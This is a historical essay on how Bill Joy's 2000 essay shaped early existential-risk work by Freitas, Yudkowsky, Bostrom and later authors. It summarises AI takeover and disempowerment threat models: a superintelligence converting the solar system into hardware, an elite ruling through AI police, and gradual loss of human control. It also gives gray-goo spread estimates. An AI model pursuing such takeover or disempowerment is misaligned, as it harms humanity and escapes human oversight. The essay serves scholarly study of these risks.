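Joy had already debated some of these people in public. On April 1, 2000, he took part in the Stanford symposium, organized by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded an announcement of the event that Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, had sent to friends of the institute. The speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec, Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, who worked on programs that evolve.

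The symposium would probably have taken place without Joy's essay. The essay had been on sale for only 19 days, so Hofstadter had probably started planning before it appeared, and the symposium's title echoes Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The event did give Joy's two main sources on robotics a chance to answer him in person.

Some of the audience took this less seriously than the speakers did. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* passed on a friend's idea for a web page that would announce that the singularity had not happened yet and advise visitors to hit "Refresh" for updates.

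### Freitas's study of gray goo

The clearest product of Joy's essay is a technical paper by Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas examined how quickly self-copying machines could consume the biosphere and whether anyone would notice in time. He wrote in his opening sentence that "recent discussions" of AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology had shown the need for such an analysis, and for those discussions he cited Joy's essay and Merkle's prepared comments for the Stanford panel.

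The paper is dated April 2000, but it cites private messages from March 22 to May 8. In the earliest, Merkle discusses how little energy nanomachines might waste, so Freitas was already working on a central part of the problem nine days after the magazine went on sale. He may have started thinking about it earlier. He could also work fast because he took many of his figures from his 1999 book, *Nanomedicine*.

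Freitas first estimated how fast gray goo could spread if nothing held it back. He put the smallest plausible replicator at about 70 million atoms and assumed it could copy itself in 100 seconds. The descendants of a single machine could then convert all the carbon in living things into more machines in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

He then looked for limits on how fast the machines could spread. Drifting on the wind from one place, they would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut this to six hours. Shortages of some elements would also slow them. Existing designs contain a much larger share of sulfur than living things and rocks do, so waiting for it might make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a clever designer could probably use less sulfur.

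Freitas found a tighter limit in waste heat. With foreseeable methods, building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get hotter to radiate more, so faster replicators would warm the planet more. Replicators that warmed it by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, their last doubling alone would take about 12 days, and people would have noticed long before then. Replicators slow enough for their heat to go unnoticed would take many years, and they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere annually just to outpace regrowth.

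Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined left time for detection and defense. This offers limited reassurance, partly because it assumes that the machines waste a lot of energy as heat. Drexler had suggested that nanomachines might in theory build things with a thousandth of that heat. In that case, the machines' last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that could do this.

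In his similarly uncomfortable "gray dust" scenario, airborne replicators take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, and multiply until they block out the Sun. Freitas calculated that the descendants of one machine could do this in two days. Instruments would detect a 1 percent dimming only about three and a half hours before full darkness. The dust would then multiply much more slowly for lack of light, which would give the defenders time to catch up. They would use a planet-wide net of microscopic fibers, carried by robots that do not replicate. They would have to release 88 kilograms of these robots at each of a million sites, and the net would sweep the atmosphere in about a day.

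Such a defense works only if people have built it beforehand, as Freitas said, so his study did not settle the dispute between Joy and Drexler over shields.

He recommended that satellites watch the Earth in infrared for unexplained hot spots and that governments start a long research program on defenses. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate on their own, though not on simulating them in software. The most technical early reply to Joy therefore also included a proposed ban, though a narrow one, close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

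In *thinking about nanotech accidents*, the Foresight Institute told members to read the study before the May gathering. Finney (2000) raised several concerns in the mailing-list post *Freitas on Gray Goo*, but thanked Freitas for "providing hard numbers in a debate which has too often been about generalities". Another post, apparently by Yudkowsky, argued that gray goo would come late in any arms race, and that humanity would first have to survive military products of nanotechnology such as diamond jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons. Nanotechnology might therefore be unsafe even if Freitas were right in every detail. This is a good objection, and Freitas's calculations don't address it.

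*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, reports that Joy responded in late 2000 by complaining about the kind of shield Freitas wanted. By then, Freitas and Merkle opposed relinquishment more firmly, arguing that trying to block nanotechnology research would make the world more dangerous because the attempt would fail and mainly slow down responsible people working on defenses.

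Freitas's study is also a documented link between Joy and Bostrom, who cited the study in 2002 when he described how replicators could destroy the biosphere. The study probably did not change Bostrom's views much. Freitas thought gray goo was highly unlikely to arise purely by accident, but Bostrom had already considered military use the greater danger since 1997.

Other people in these circles had worried about gray goo for years and were a little irritated by the attention Joy got. Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer who had commented on Freitas's draft, reprinted the essay in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* with his own comments between the paragraphs. He recalled being depressed for months after reading *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that some people in these circles had seen the danger long before Joy did, "possibly because we weren't busy building a successful computer company",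 and that those who then tried to work out how to build gray goo found it harder than they had expected.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. His views on risk were then changing. In *Staring into the Singularity*, first posted in 1996, he had written that people's only responsibility was to create something smarter than themselves, and that any problems after that were not theirs to solve. The institute began with a similar outlook and aimed to bring about the singularity sooner.

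A year later, Yudkowsky (2001) was treating the AI's goals as a problem that people did have to solve. In the nearly 300-page *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". He expected that an AI able to improve itself might quickly go far beyond the human level. He argued that its designers therefore could not rely on it being stupid or deceived. They should also assume that they could not restrain it by force, so the only remaining safeguard was for the AI to want to help people.

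Yudkowsky did not think that a list of rules could achieve this. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both parties really want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would understand that aim and choose whichever side was safer. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if one of its programmers had described it incorrectly.

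Yudkowsky also answered a standard objection, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He argued that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's action would be unfriendly. People must therefore have some ability to judge such cases, and if designers could give an AI the same ability, the problem might not arise.

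Bostrom's 2002 paper uses nearly the same story as its example of a badly programmed superintelligence and refers readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis. Joy's essay contains nothing like it. Early work on existential risk therefore drew on the Singularity Institute, rather than Joy, for this account of how AI could cause disaster.

Joy based his account of the danger on Moravec's comparison of humans to South American marsupials, which treats robots as a rival species that it would be sensible not to create. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons projected human traits onto machines. One section of his book is titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", and others deal with the assumption that AIs would want to retaliate or rebel. He argued that natural selection made animals selfish, but an AI's drives would depend on its designers.

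That argument works against stories of robot revolt, but it is less convincing against Moravec, whose robots displace people through economic competition. If many AIs compete and copy themselves, selection could make them selfish even if their designers did not. Eugene Leitl made this point to Yudkowsky on a mailing list in April 2001, saying he expected AIs under evolutionary pressure to become powerful and have their own agendas. Who is right depends largely on whether one carefully designed AI would get far enough ahead to prevent such a competition.

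Leitl thought that Joy was "right on the money" and asked developers to "hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied on April 30, ten days after the start of the gathering where Bostrom presented his paper. He used Bostrom's word "existential" and asked whether the paper was out yet. He argued that such risks could be minimized but not eliminated, and that people should develop Friendly AI before nanotechnology because success with AI would help with nanotechnology more than the reverse. Bostrom gave the same reason in his published paper for wanting superintelligence early, though the two men were in contact and either could have influenced the other.

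Yudkowsky then wrote that someone who cannot tolerate any existential risk will prefer a 1 percent chance of no risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk to a 20 percent risk. The first option is worse, since its overall risk is about 59 percent. He thought Joy was making this mistake by supporting a ban, because a failed ban would leave AI or nanotechnology to rogue groups working in secret.

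The arithmetic is correct, but Joy would have disputed the 1 percent chance that relinquishment would succeed, because he believed strict verification could work. With Yudkowsky's other two numbers, relinquishment becomes the better choice if its chance of working is above two in three. That is a demanding standard, but someone who believed a ban would meet it would not be reasoning wrongly about risk. Leitl had also asked only for a delay, which Yudkowsky's example doesn't include.

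*Creating Friendly AI* has about two pages on relinquishment. In the table of contents, Yudkowsky marked relinquishment and regulation with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The word "relinquishment" suggests that Joy's proposal, or the debate about it, prompted him to discuss the subject. The institute later presented Friendly AI as an alternative to the global restrictions Joy wanted.

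The people around Yudkowsky were already asking about goals for their own reasons, so his new concern about them may not have come from Joy, although it developed in the year after the essay. For the May 2000 gathering, the AI developer Peter Voss proposed a session on "run-away AI" to discuss whether anyone could predict or guide the goals of such a system, on the assumption that nobody could contain it. Another organizer, Josh Hall, asked how to give machines a sense of right and wrong, because he expected intelligent robots to find loopholes in any fixed laws. These questions are much closer to *Creating Friendly AI* than anything in Joy's essay.

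### The smaller groups and the people they shared

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002. Both already belonged to this network. Phoenix had commented on Freitas's study, and Foresight had tentatively scheduled him for a session on surveillance at the May 2000 gathering. He also co-wrote the 2004 paper with Drexler that moved away from self-replicating machines, which helped to weaken the scenario that had made Joy's account of nanotechnology so alarming.

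The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks from technology, hosts a copy of Freitas's study on its website. This connects the foundation to Joy's essay indirectly, but does not show why its founders started it.

The same few people kept reading one another's drafts and attending one another's meetings. The table lists some of them. A dash means the documents show no role.

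| Person | Foresight's guidelines or May 2000 gathering | Freitas's study | Bostrom's 2002 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy | Suggested changes to the guidelines | Cited | Cited; thanked for discussions |
| Robert Freitas | Reviewed the guidelines | Author | Cited; commented on the draft |
| Ralph Merkle | Helped draft and revise the guidelines | Commented on the draft | – |
| Pat Parker | Attended the Monterey workshop | – | Thanked for discussions |
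| Robin Hanson | Planned sessions on economics | – | Commented on the draft |
| Chris Phoenix, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Provisional session organizer | Commented on the draft | – |
| Mike Treder, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | – | – | Commented on the draft |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute | – | Commented on the draft | Cited |
| Brian Atkins, Singularity Institute | – | – | Commented on the draft |
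| Mark Gubrud | – | – | Cited; commented on the draft |

In a group this small, citations are a poor guide to who influenced whom. Nearly everyone would have known Joy's argument, whether or not they mentioned it in print, and some had discussed it with him. But the group had also been talking about Drexler's machines for years, so an idea that several of them shared in 2001 could easily be older than the essay.

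### An audience and an opponent, or programs already set?

Foresight's history suggests that its program was already set before Joy's essay. Drexler had predicted in *Engines of Creation* that nanotechnology would eventually "seize public attention", and hoped that people would have worked out some sound ideas by then. Foresight was founded in 1986 in response to the book, and its 2000 press release quoted this passage. The institute had spent 14 years preparing for the sort of attention that Joy's essay brought, so it's hardly surprising that it responded with a document it had already drafted.

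The essay mattered more as a source of urgency. Freitas could have done his calculations in 1999, but no one had made a systematic assessment of that kind before. Without Joy, Freitas might have done them later for *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, but then Bostrom would not have had them in 2002. Joy was mainly a convenient opponent for Yudkowsky, who could have written almost all of *Creating Friendly AI* without him.

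None of these organizations adopted Joy's policy, though Freitas's moratorium came closest. The essay seems to have persuaded more people outside their circle. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits Joy with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been warning about for decades. One of those groups, ETC, later demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues were dealt with.

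## Which of the essay's arguments did early existential-risk work leave out?

Bostrom, Rees, Freitas and Yudkowsky wrote mostly about disasters that begin at a particular moment, such as the release of a plague or the launch of a badly designed AI. Joy's essay also included a slower scenario, in which people lose control of their future, and eventually the means to live, without any accident or attack. The first writers on existential risk did little to develop it. Bostrom came closest, in an appendix that doesn't mention Joy.

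### Four arguments about slow displacement

Kaczynski's passage, which Joy found in Kurzweil's book, contains two of these arguments. One is that people will drift into depending on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski denies that people would choose to give machines power or that the machines would seize it. Each step toward dependence is sensible for whoever takes it, and no machine has to be hostile or even badly programmed.

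The other concerns a small elite that controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labor. A few people already control large systems, but Kaczynski expects this elite to have better techniques for managing everyone else. He describes an elite that kills the rest of humanity, one that keeps them like domestic animals, and a humane one that uses propaganda or biological techniques to lower their birth rate until they die out.

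Joy took his argument about markets from Moravec, who thought that competition among robot industries would drive the price of necessities beyond what people could afford. He also thought taxes on the robots could delay this, so the outcome in his account depends on whether governments keep collecting them.

Joy added the argument about competition. The physicists at Los Alamos had at least begun with an enemy to beat, but Joy thought the developers of the new technologies had none, and that habit, desire, the economic system and a "competitive need to know" drove them instead. Such pressure could continue even if nobody wanted the result.

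Joy did not take the first three arguments much further himself. He treated Kaczynski's passage as a case of unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics, and called Moravec's a "textbook dystopia". He then turned to self-replication, which worried him most. His remedy, relinquishment, also suits that worry better. It might prevent someone from inventing a plague, but it is hard to say which knowledge people should give up to stop companies from delegating decisions to software. Danny Hillis predicted that people would gradually get used to merging with robots, which also describes Kaczynski's drift fairly well.

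The passage was also already public, since it comes from the manifesto that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had jointly published under duress. Joy brought it to technical readers and made it more respectable.

### Bostrom's evolutionary whimper

The nearest counterpart in Bostrom's 2002 paper is a "whimper" in which evolution wears away what people value. He describes it briefly in the main text and then sets it out in eleven steps in an appendix, which he calls a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof.

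He begins by warning that evolution may not always lead to greater complexity. It did on Earth, but observers could only exist where it had. Humans now evolve too slowly to notice, mainly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. A mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or a copy of a human brain, could reproduce almost instantly if it had the resources. It could also predict which changes would help it compete and make them at once. Evolution among such minds could therefore be very fast.

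Bostrom then argues that this evolution would work against "hobbyists", his term for those who spend resources on activities that people value but that have little economic use. Rivals who spent everything on growth would have an advantage over them. Humans play, but presumably because play was useful to their ancestors. Nothing guarantees that the useful activities of the future will be ones we value, or even that the minds engaged in them will be conscious.

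Bostrom distinguishes two ways for the hobbyists to lose. Their share of a growing total could shrink, or they could lose what they have and die out. As an invented example of the first, suppose hobbyists and their rivals start with equal resources, which grow by 9 percent a year for the hobbyists and 10 percent for the rivals. The hobbyists' share falls from half to about 29 percent after a century and about 1 percent after five centuries, although they are far richer than when they began. Bostrom thinks they would suffer only this relative decline if someone could enforce property rights almost perfectly, even across cosmic distances. Otherwise, he fears that more efficient competitors would drive them to extinction.

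The only way to avoid this may be to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing everyone who is not a hobbyist. But a society that subsidizes its hobbyists would eventually lose to one that doesn't, so the tax would have to apply everywhere. Bostrom concludes that this may require a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organization. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could allow much diversity beneath it. He does not predict whether one will form, but he says the process might be impossible to stop once it has started, so choices made fairly soon could decide the outcome.

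### How close this is to Moravec

Bostrom's argument has much the same structure as Moravec's. In both, competition among highly productive machines eliminates those who can't keep up, nobody intends any harm, and taxation might protect the losers. Bostrom also explains why taxation could fail to protect them. In the extract that Joy printed, Moravec relies on governments to tax the robots and doesn't consider what would happen if one country refused.

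Moravec and Bostrom differ about who loses. Under the heading "The Short Run", Moravec described robots displacing biological people. Bostrom defined a whimper as something that happens only after a posthuman civilization has arisen, so its victims may be enhanced humans or computer copies of them who still enjoy music.

Moravec's scenario doesn't fit neatly into any of Bostrom's four classes. It is probably too slow to be a bang, and it isn't a crunch, because in a crunch human life goes on. Shrieks and whimpers both require posthumans, which Bostrom defines as beings we might one day be able to become, and robots that were never human may not qualify. If the robots count as Earth-originating intelligent life, the death of every human would not annihilate that life either. A classification written with Moravec's passage in mind would probably have had a clearer place for it.

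For the whimper, Bostrom refers readers to his companion paper on the future of human evolution and to work by Robin Hanson, Robert Freitas and Alexander Chislenko. Hanson's paper describes a race to colonize space in which selection favors colonists who put all their resources into sending out more probes, until they have used up the resources everyone shares. Bostrom cites Moravec elsewhere, but only on computing power and superintelligence. One of the works he cites is *Robot*, the book from which Joy took the passage on markets, so Bostrom could have found the argument there without reading Joy.

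Kaczynski's elite appears in the 2002 paper only in an altered form. Bostrom imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence, forms a world government and imposes its own values. The danger is that the group gains power suddenly and may have bad values. Kaczynski argued that the rest of the population would be of no use to anyone, which could happen slowly and under many governments. Bostrom doesn't discuss gradual dependence on machines, and he treats commercial potential mainly as a reason bans fail.

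In a note, he does dismiss one story about robots, calling the probability that humanity will die in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability "extremely small". He was thinking of the story as told in the mass media and in *March of the Machines*, a book by the roboticist Kevin Warwick. This doesn't affect Moravec's or Kaczynski's arguments, since neither predicted a war.

### Why the slow arguments dropped out

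None of the early scholars seems to have explained the omission, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The obvious one is Kaczynski's crimes, since Joy had spent a paragraph distancing himself from them, and a philosopher trying to establish extinction as an academic subject had little to gain by quoting a murderer. But that doesn't explain why they also left out the argument about markets made by Moravec, a respected roboticist whom Bostrom already cited.

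Sudden disasters were also easier to study. Bostrom calls bangs "conceptually easy" and the evolutionary whimper more complicated. Freitas could calculate how fast gray goo would spread, but nobody could measure dependence on machines or tell when it had become permanent, as it must to count as an existential risk. Yet Bostrom, warning about the influence of films and novels, had also suggested that we may want to give boring hypotheses more credence. A gradual loss of human control, as companies hand over their purchasing decisions across decades, is one such hypothesis.

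These scholars' expectations of advanced technology probably mattered more. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early partly because it "could advise us on policy". Taking such advice is how Kaczynski's drift into dependence on machines begins, but someone who expects the machines to be wise and well designed would see it as a benefit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also took seriously the possibility of one mind suddenly improving itself and gaining power over everything else. In that case there would be no time for a slow economic squeeze, and the first superintelligence's goals would matter far more than the price of land.

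### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Early scholars discussed Joy's warning about small groups, but not very precisely. Bostrom stated it more precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

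Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history in which physicists in the 1930s discover that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. If a government closed the physics departments, every banned physicist would start guessing at the secret, and the government could never confiscate all the glass. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

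Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so it could fall well short of an existential disaster. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that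 it is false.

Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities includes Joy's knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or a billion, so devastating civilization might take hundreds of attackers or only one, and halving the number of willing attackers would prevent the devastation in only a narrow range of cases.

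Bostrom also gives competition a larger role than he did in 2002. Some vulnerabilities need no malicious person, because ordinary actors have strong incentives to do something that is disastrous when enough of them do it. In a note, he considers a race to build superintelligence in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone less cautious. This is close to Joy's worry about a process that nobody controls.

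In a section headed "Technological relinquishment", Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention, which Joy had not proposed, but accepts that people should give up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers. Because he doubts that restraint could cover every case, he argues that only far stronger policing and global governance could stabilize the world in general. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock, and gives it the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag".

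In another note, Bostrom describes a ruler much like Kaczynski's elite. He supposes that an AI police force can suppress any resistance and that robots can replace human workers, so the ruler could kill much of the population without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. He is fairly reassuring about this, because such a ruler could also stay in power without killing anyone, and automation would create so much wealth that a decent living for everybody would cost little. But a population that lives comfortably only because a ruler it can't remove allows it to is in almost the same position as Kaczynski's domestic animals.

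Bostrom's 2019 paper cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation* but nothing by Joy, Moravec or Kaczynski. Bostrom knew Joy's essay, which he had cited in 2002, but he had written about lone attackers before the essay appeared, so the 2019 paper most likely continues his own earlier work.

Robin Hanson replied skeptically on his blog in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. But many people in technology, he wrote, were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, and he had yet to see a data series showing this for any of those harms. The objection also applies to Joy, who offered no such data. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single unexpected discovery could create the danger without any earlier trend.

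### Gradual disempowerment

Loss of control without a takeover returned as a main subject in 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labor and thought to function. Companies have had to pay people for their work, with wages making up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and people could spend that money on what they wanted. States have needed the cooperation of taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

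If AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. The systems can then drift away from what people want, even if every AI does as its operator asks. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually people may be unable to command resources, affect outcomes, or perhaps even feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

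All four of the arguments in Joy's essay have close counterparts here.

| Argument in Joy's essay | Version in Kulveit and colleagues | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| People hand decisions to machines until they can't take them back | Companies delegate to AI, and markets become too fast and complex for people to follow | Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose to those that don't |
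| An elite no longer needs the population | A state that gets its revenue and security from AI has less reason to serve its citizens | Politicians may lose real control as well |
| Robot industries price people out of existence | AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials | Markets may also stop maintaining supply chains that people need |
| Competition keeps development going | Companies and states that hold back fall behind | The same pressure weakens attempts to regulate |

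Kulveit and colleagues also have an answer to Moravec's taxes. If a government taxes AI and supports everyone from the proceeds, people rely for their income on a state that no longer depends on them. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so needing citizens' taxes can't be the only thing that keeps a state responsive to them.

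"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence to AI. It suggests measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but expects limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Any country that adopted such limits alone would lose wealth and power to the others, and this same problem led Bostrom to the singleton.

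The reference list again contains nothing by Joy, Moravec or Kaczynski. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 account of the whimper, and their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment closely resembles his two ways of losing a competition. They also cite Hanson and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether competition from AI might make basic necessities unaffordable. The documented influences are therefore Bostrom, Hanson and economics. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, which recalls Kaczynski's domestic animals, but the comparison is too obvious to be good evidence of borrowing. They probably arrived at Kaczynski's two arguments independently, although someone who had read Joy's essay years earlier and forgotten it would cite the same sources.

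*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Moravec's scenario ends the same way, but he emphasized rising prices rather than lost incomes. The paper classes the risk as unintentional and as the product of many agents. Societies would therefore have to manage much of it after AI systems are built, through how they adopt the systems and provide for people's needs.

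*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. Kaczynski started from a similar assumption, that computer scientists succeed, and Joy expected computer chips to keep improving for another 30 years. Anyone who makes this argument should defend the assumption, but the argument doesn't strictly need progress to be uninterrupted. If AI stalled for 20 years and then advanced again, the same pressures would return, though governments would have had 20 more years to prepare.

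## How do other early academic works and later histories of the field rank the essay?

Academic writers after Bostrom and Rees often knew Joy's essay but made little use of it, and histories of the field tend to give it a paragraph or leave it out. It ranks low partly because Joy founded no institute and defined no term, and people who write a field's history usually start from its institutions and definitions.

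### Posner, Matheny and the 2008 volume

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and legal scholar, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He discusses accidents with particle accelerators, nanotechnology and AI, and suggests that slowing technology may be the right response. He also fears that robots might have as little regard for people as people have for chimpanzees. These concerns resemble Joy's, but *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a post by MIRI (the later name of the institute Yudkowsky founded), concludes that Posner seems not to have known the work of Joy, Moravec, Bostrom or Yudkowsky on AI. Apparently he knew only Kurzweil's 1999 book, which had alarmed Joy.

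If MIRI is right, Posner began with the same book as Joy and independently reached a similar fear and remedy. This makes it more plausible that other writers of the period also reached their conclusions independently. But MIRI could only infer what Posner knew from what he left out, and a judge might have heard of a much-discussed magazine article without thinking it worth citing.

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny 2007) cites Joy's essay along with books by Leslie, Rees and Posner, and Bostrom's 2002 paper, so by 2007 the essay was respectable enough to cite in *Risk Analysis*, a technical journal. Jason Matheny, then at the Johns Hopkins school of public health, argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction is very unlikely, because it would save all future human lives. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level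 asteroid impacts. Joy's essay can't have helped much with this calculation, because Joy did not discuss asteroids or put a value on future lives, and nobody could easily estimate the cost of the remedy he proposed.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, brought together specialists on many different dangers for the first time. The editors thank 22 people, including Joy, for "pleasant and useful discussions", which makes this at least the second time Bostrom thanked him in print. Just before that, they thank Leslie for "stimulating our interest in extreme risk many years ago". This is unusually direct evidence about who first interested Bostrom in the subject, and it fits the dates of his early papers.

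The volume's index lists Joy on only two pages. Both are in a chapter by the sociologist James Hughes on how beliefs about the end of the world shape people's responses to real threats, and the index gives the same pages for "Luddite apocalypticism". It does not list Joy in the chapters on biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI, his three subjects. Joy therefore seems to serve mainly as an example of public alarm. In his foreword, Rees repeated his warning about the power of individuals but did not mention Joy.

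### Brown and Duguid on tunnel vision

The most substantial academic objection to Joy came from outside these circles, from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), published a month after the essay, they accused him of tunnel vision because he saw technology rushing towards society but missed the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that would redirect it.

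In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) took their main example from nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would supply heat and light to every household and that families would travel by nuclear rocket. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Regulation, protest, accidents and the interests of coal and gas producers had slowed construction, and nobody could have predicted this from the physics alone.

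They thought genetic engineering was already going the same way. A year or so before Joy's essay it had looked unstoppable, but then consumers boycotted modified foods and the seed company Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing its modified corn, StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn contaminated other crops.

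Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they assumed every step after the first was trivial. Joy had gone from peptides that copy themselves in a laboratory to a robot species, and from computer simulations of nanomachines to nanomachines out of control. Brown and Duguid still expected his warning to help prevent what he feared, because people who hear a warning can act on it. In their view, Thomas Malthus had helped prevent the starvation he predicted from population growth, and Wells had helped prevent technology from crushing society, as he had predicted it would.

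Their objection answers some of Joy's fears much better than others. A boycott can stop a company that needs customers, and a regulator can stop a power plant that needs a license, but neither would stop a molecular biologist with Kaczynski's motives. Joy's scenario of knowledge-enabled mass destruction depends on such people. It was also a little unfair to say that he saw no social controls, since he had asked for treaties, inspections and a professional oath. He did not explain why anyone would adopt them, and the history of nuclear power could have helped him do so.

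Their technical judgments have had mixed success. They pointed out that nobody had described a detailed route from simulated nanomachines to working ones, and the machines Joy feared still do not exist. But they also wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the language, learning or common sense of a five-year-old. AI models now use language far better than any child, so Joy's alarm about robotics now looks more justified than their reassurance.

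The early writers on existential risk made little use of the objection. A notice on the Foresight Institute's site called the first reply "worthwhile" and quoted its passage on nanotechnology, but the institute had drafted its safety rules by then. Brown and Duguid also argued that any self-copying machine depends on its material surroundings, which people could use to limit it. Freitas's study and Foresight's rules already relied on such limits.

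Bostrom's 2002 paper is compatible with only a small part of what they said, because he thought governments could delay a lucrative technology but probably not prevent it. Nuclear power is a difficult case for him, since it was feasible and valuable but stalled for decades in the United States. It didn't disappear, though, and other countries kept building plants, so he could reply that social resistance only delays a technology.

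A similar criticism appeared inside the field much later. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential-risk studies up to 2020, fault early scholars for tracing a simple chain of causes from a trigger to a disaster. They prefer recent work that asks why societies are vulnerable and exposed to a hazard. This approach is close to what Brown and Duguid wanted, but Beard and Torres attribute it to disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and don't connect it with any reply to Joy.

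### Where the histories begin

Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper because Bostrom considered all the threats together and was concerned with humanity's lost potential as well as its extinction. They name Leslie and Rees as the most notable of the others who helped found the field. They divide later work into three overlapping waves. Transhumanists dominated the first. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and the third studies global systems.

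Beard and Torres give Joy one paragraph, in the part on the first wave. After explaining that transhumanists wanted technologies that could also kill everyone, they quote Joy's "famous" article, in which he "eloquently warned" that people might have to give such technologies up. They reply that the transhumanists' goals might be unreachable without these technologies, so somebody had to study how to develop them safely. In this account, Joy states the alternative that the field's founders rejected. That role is more important than a single paragraph suggests, but it follows from the logic of the two positions. Beard and Torres offer no evidence that anyone took up the subject in order to answer him.

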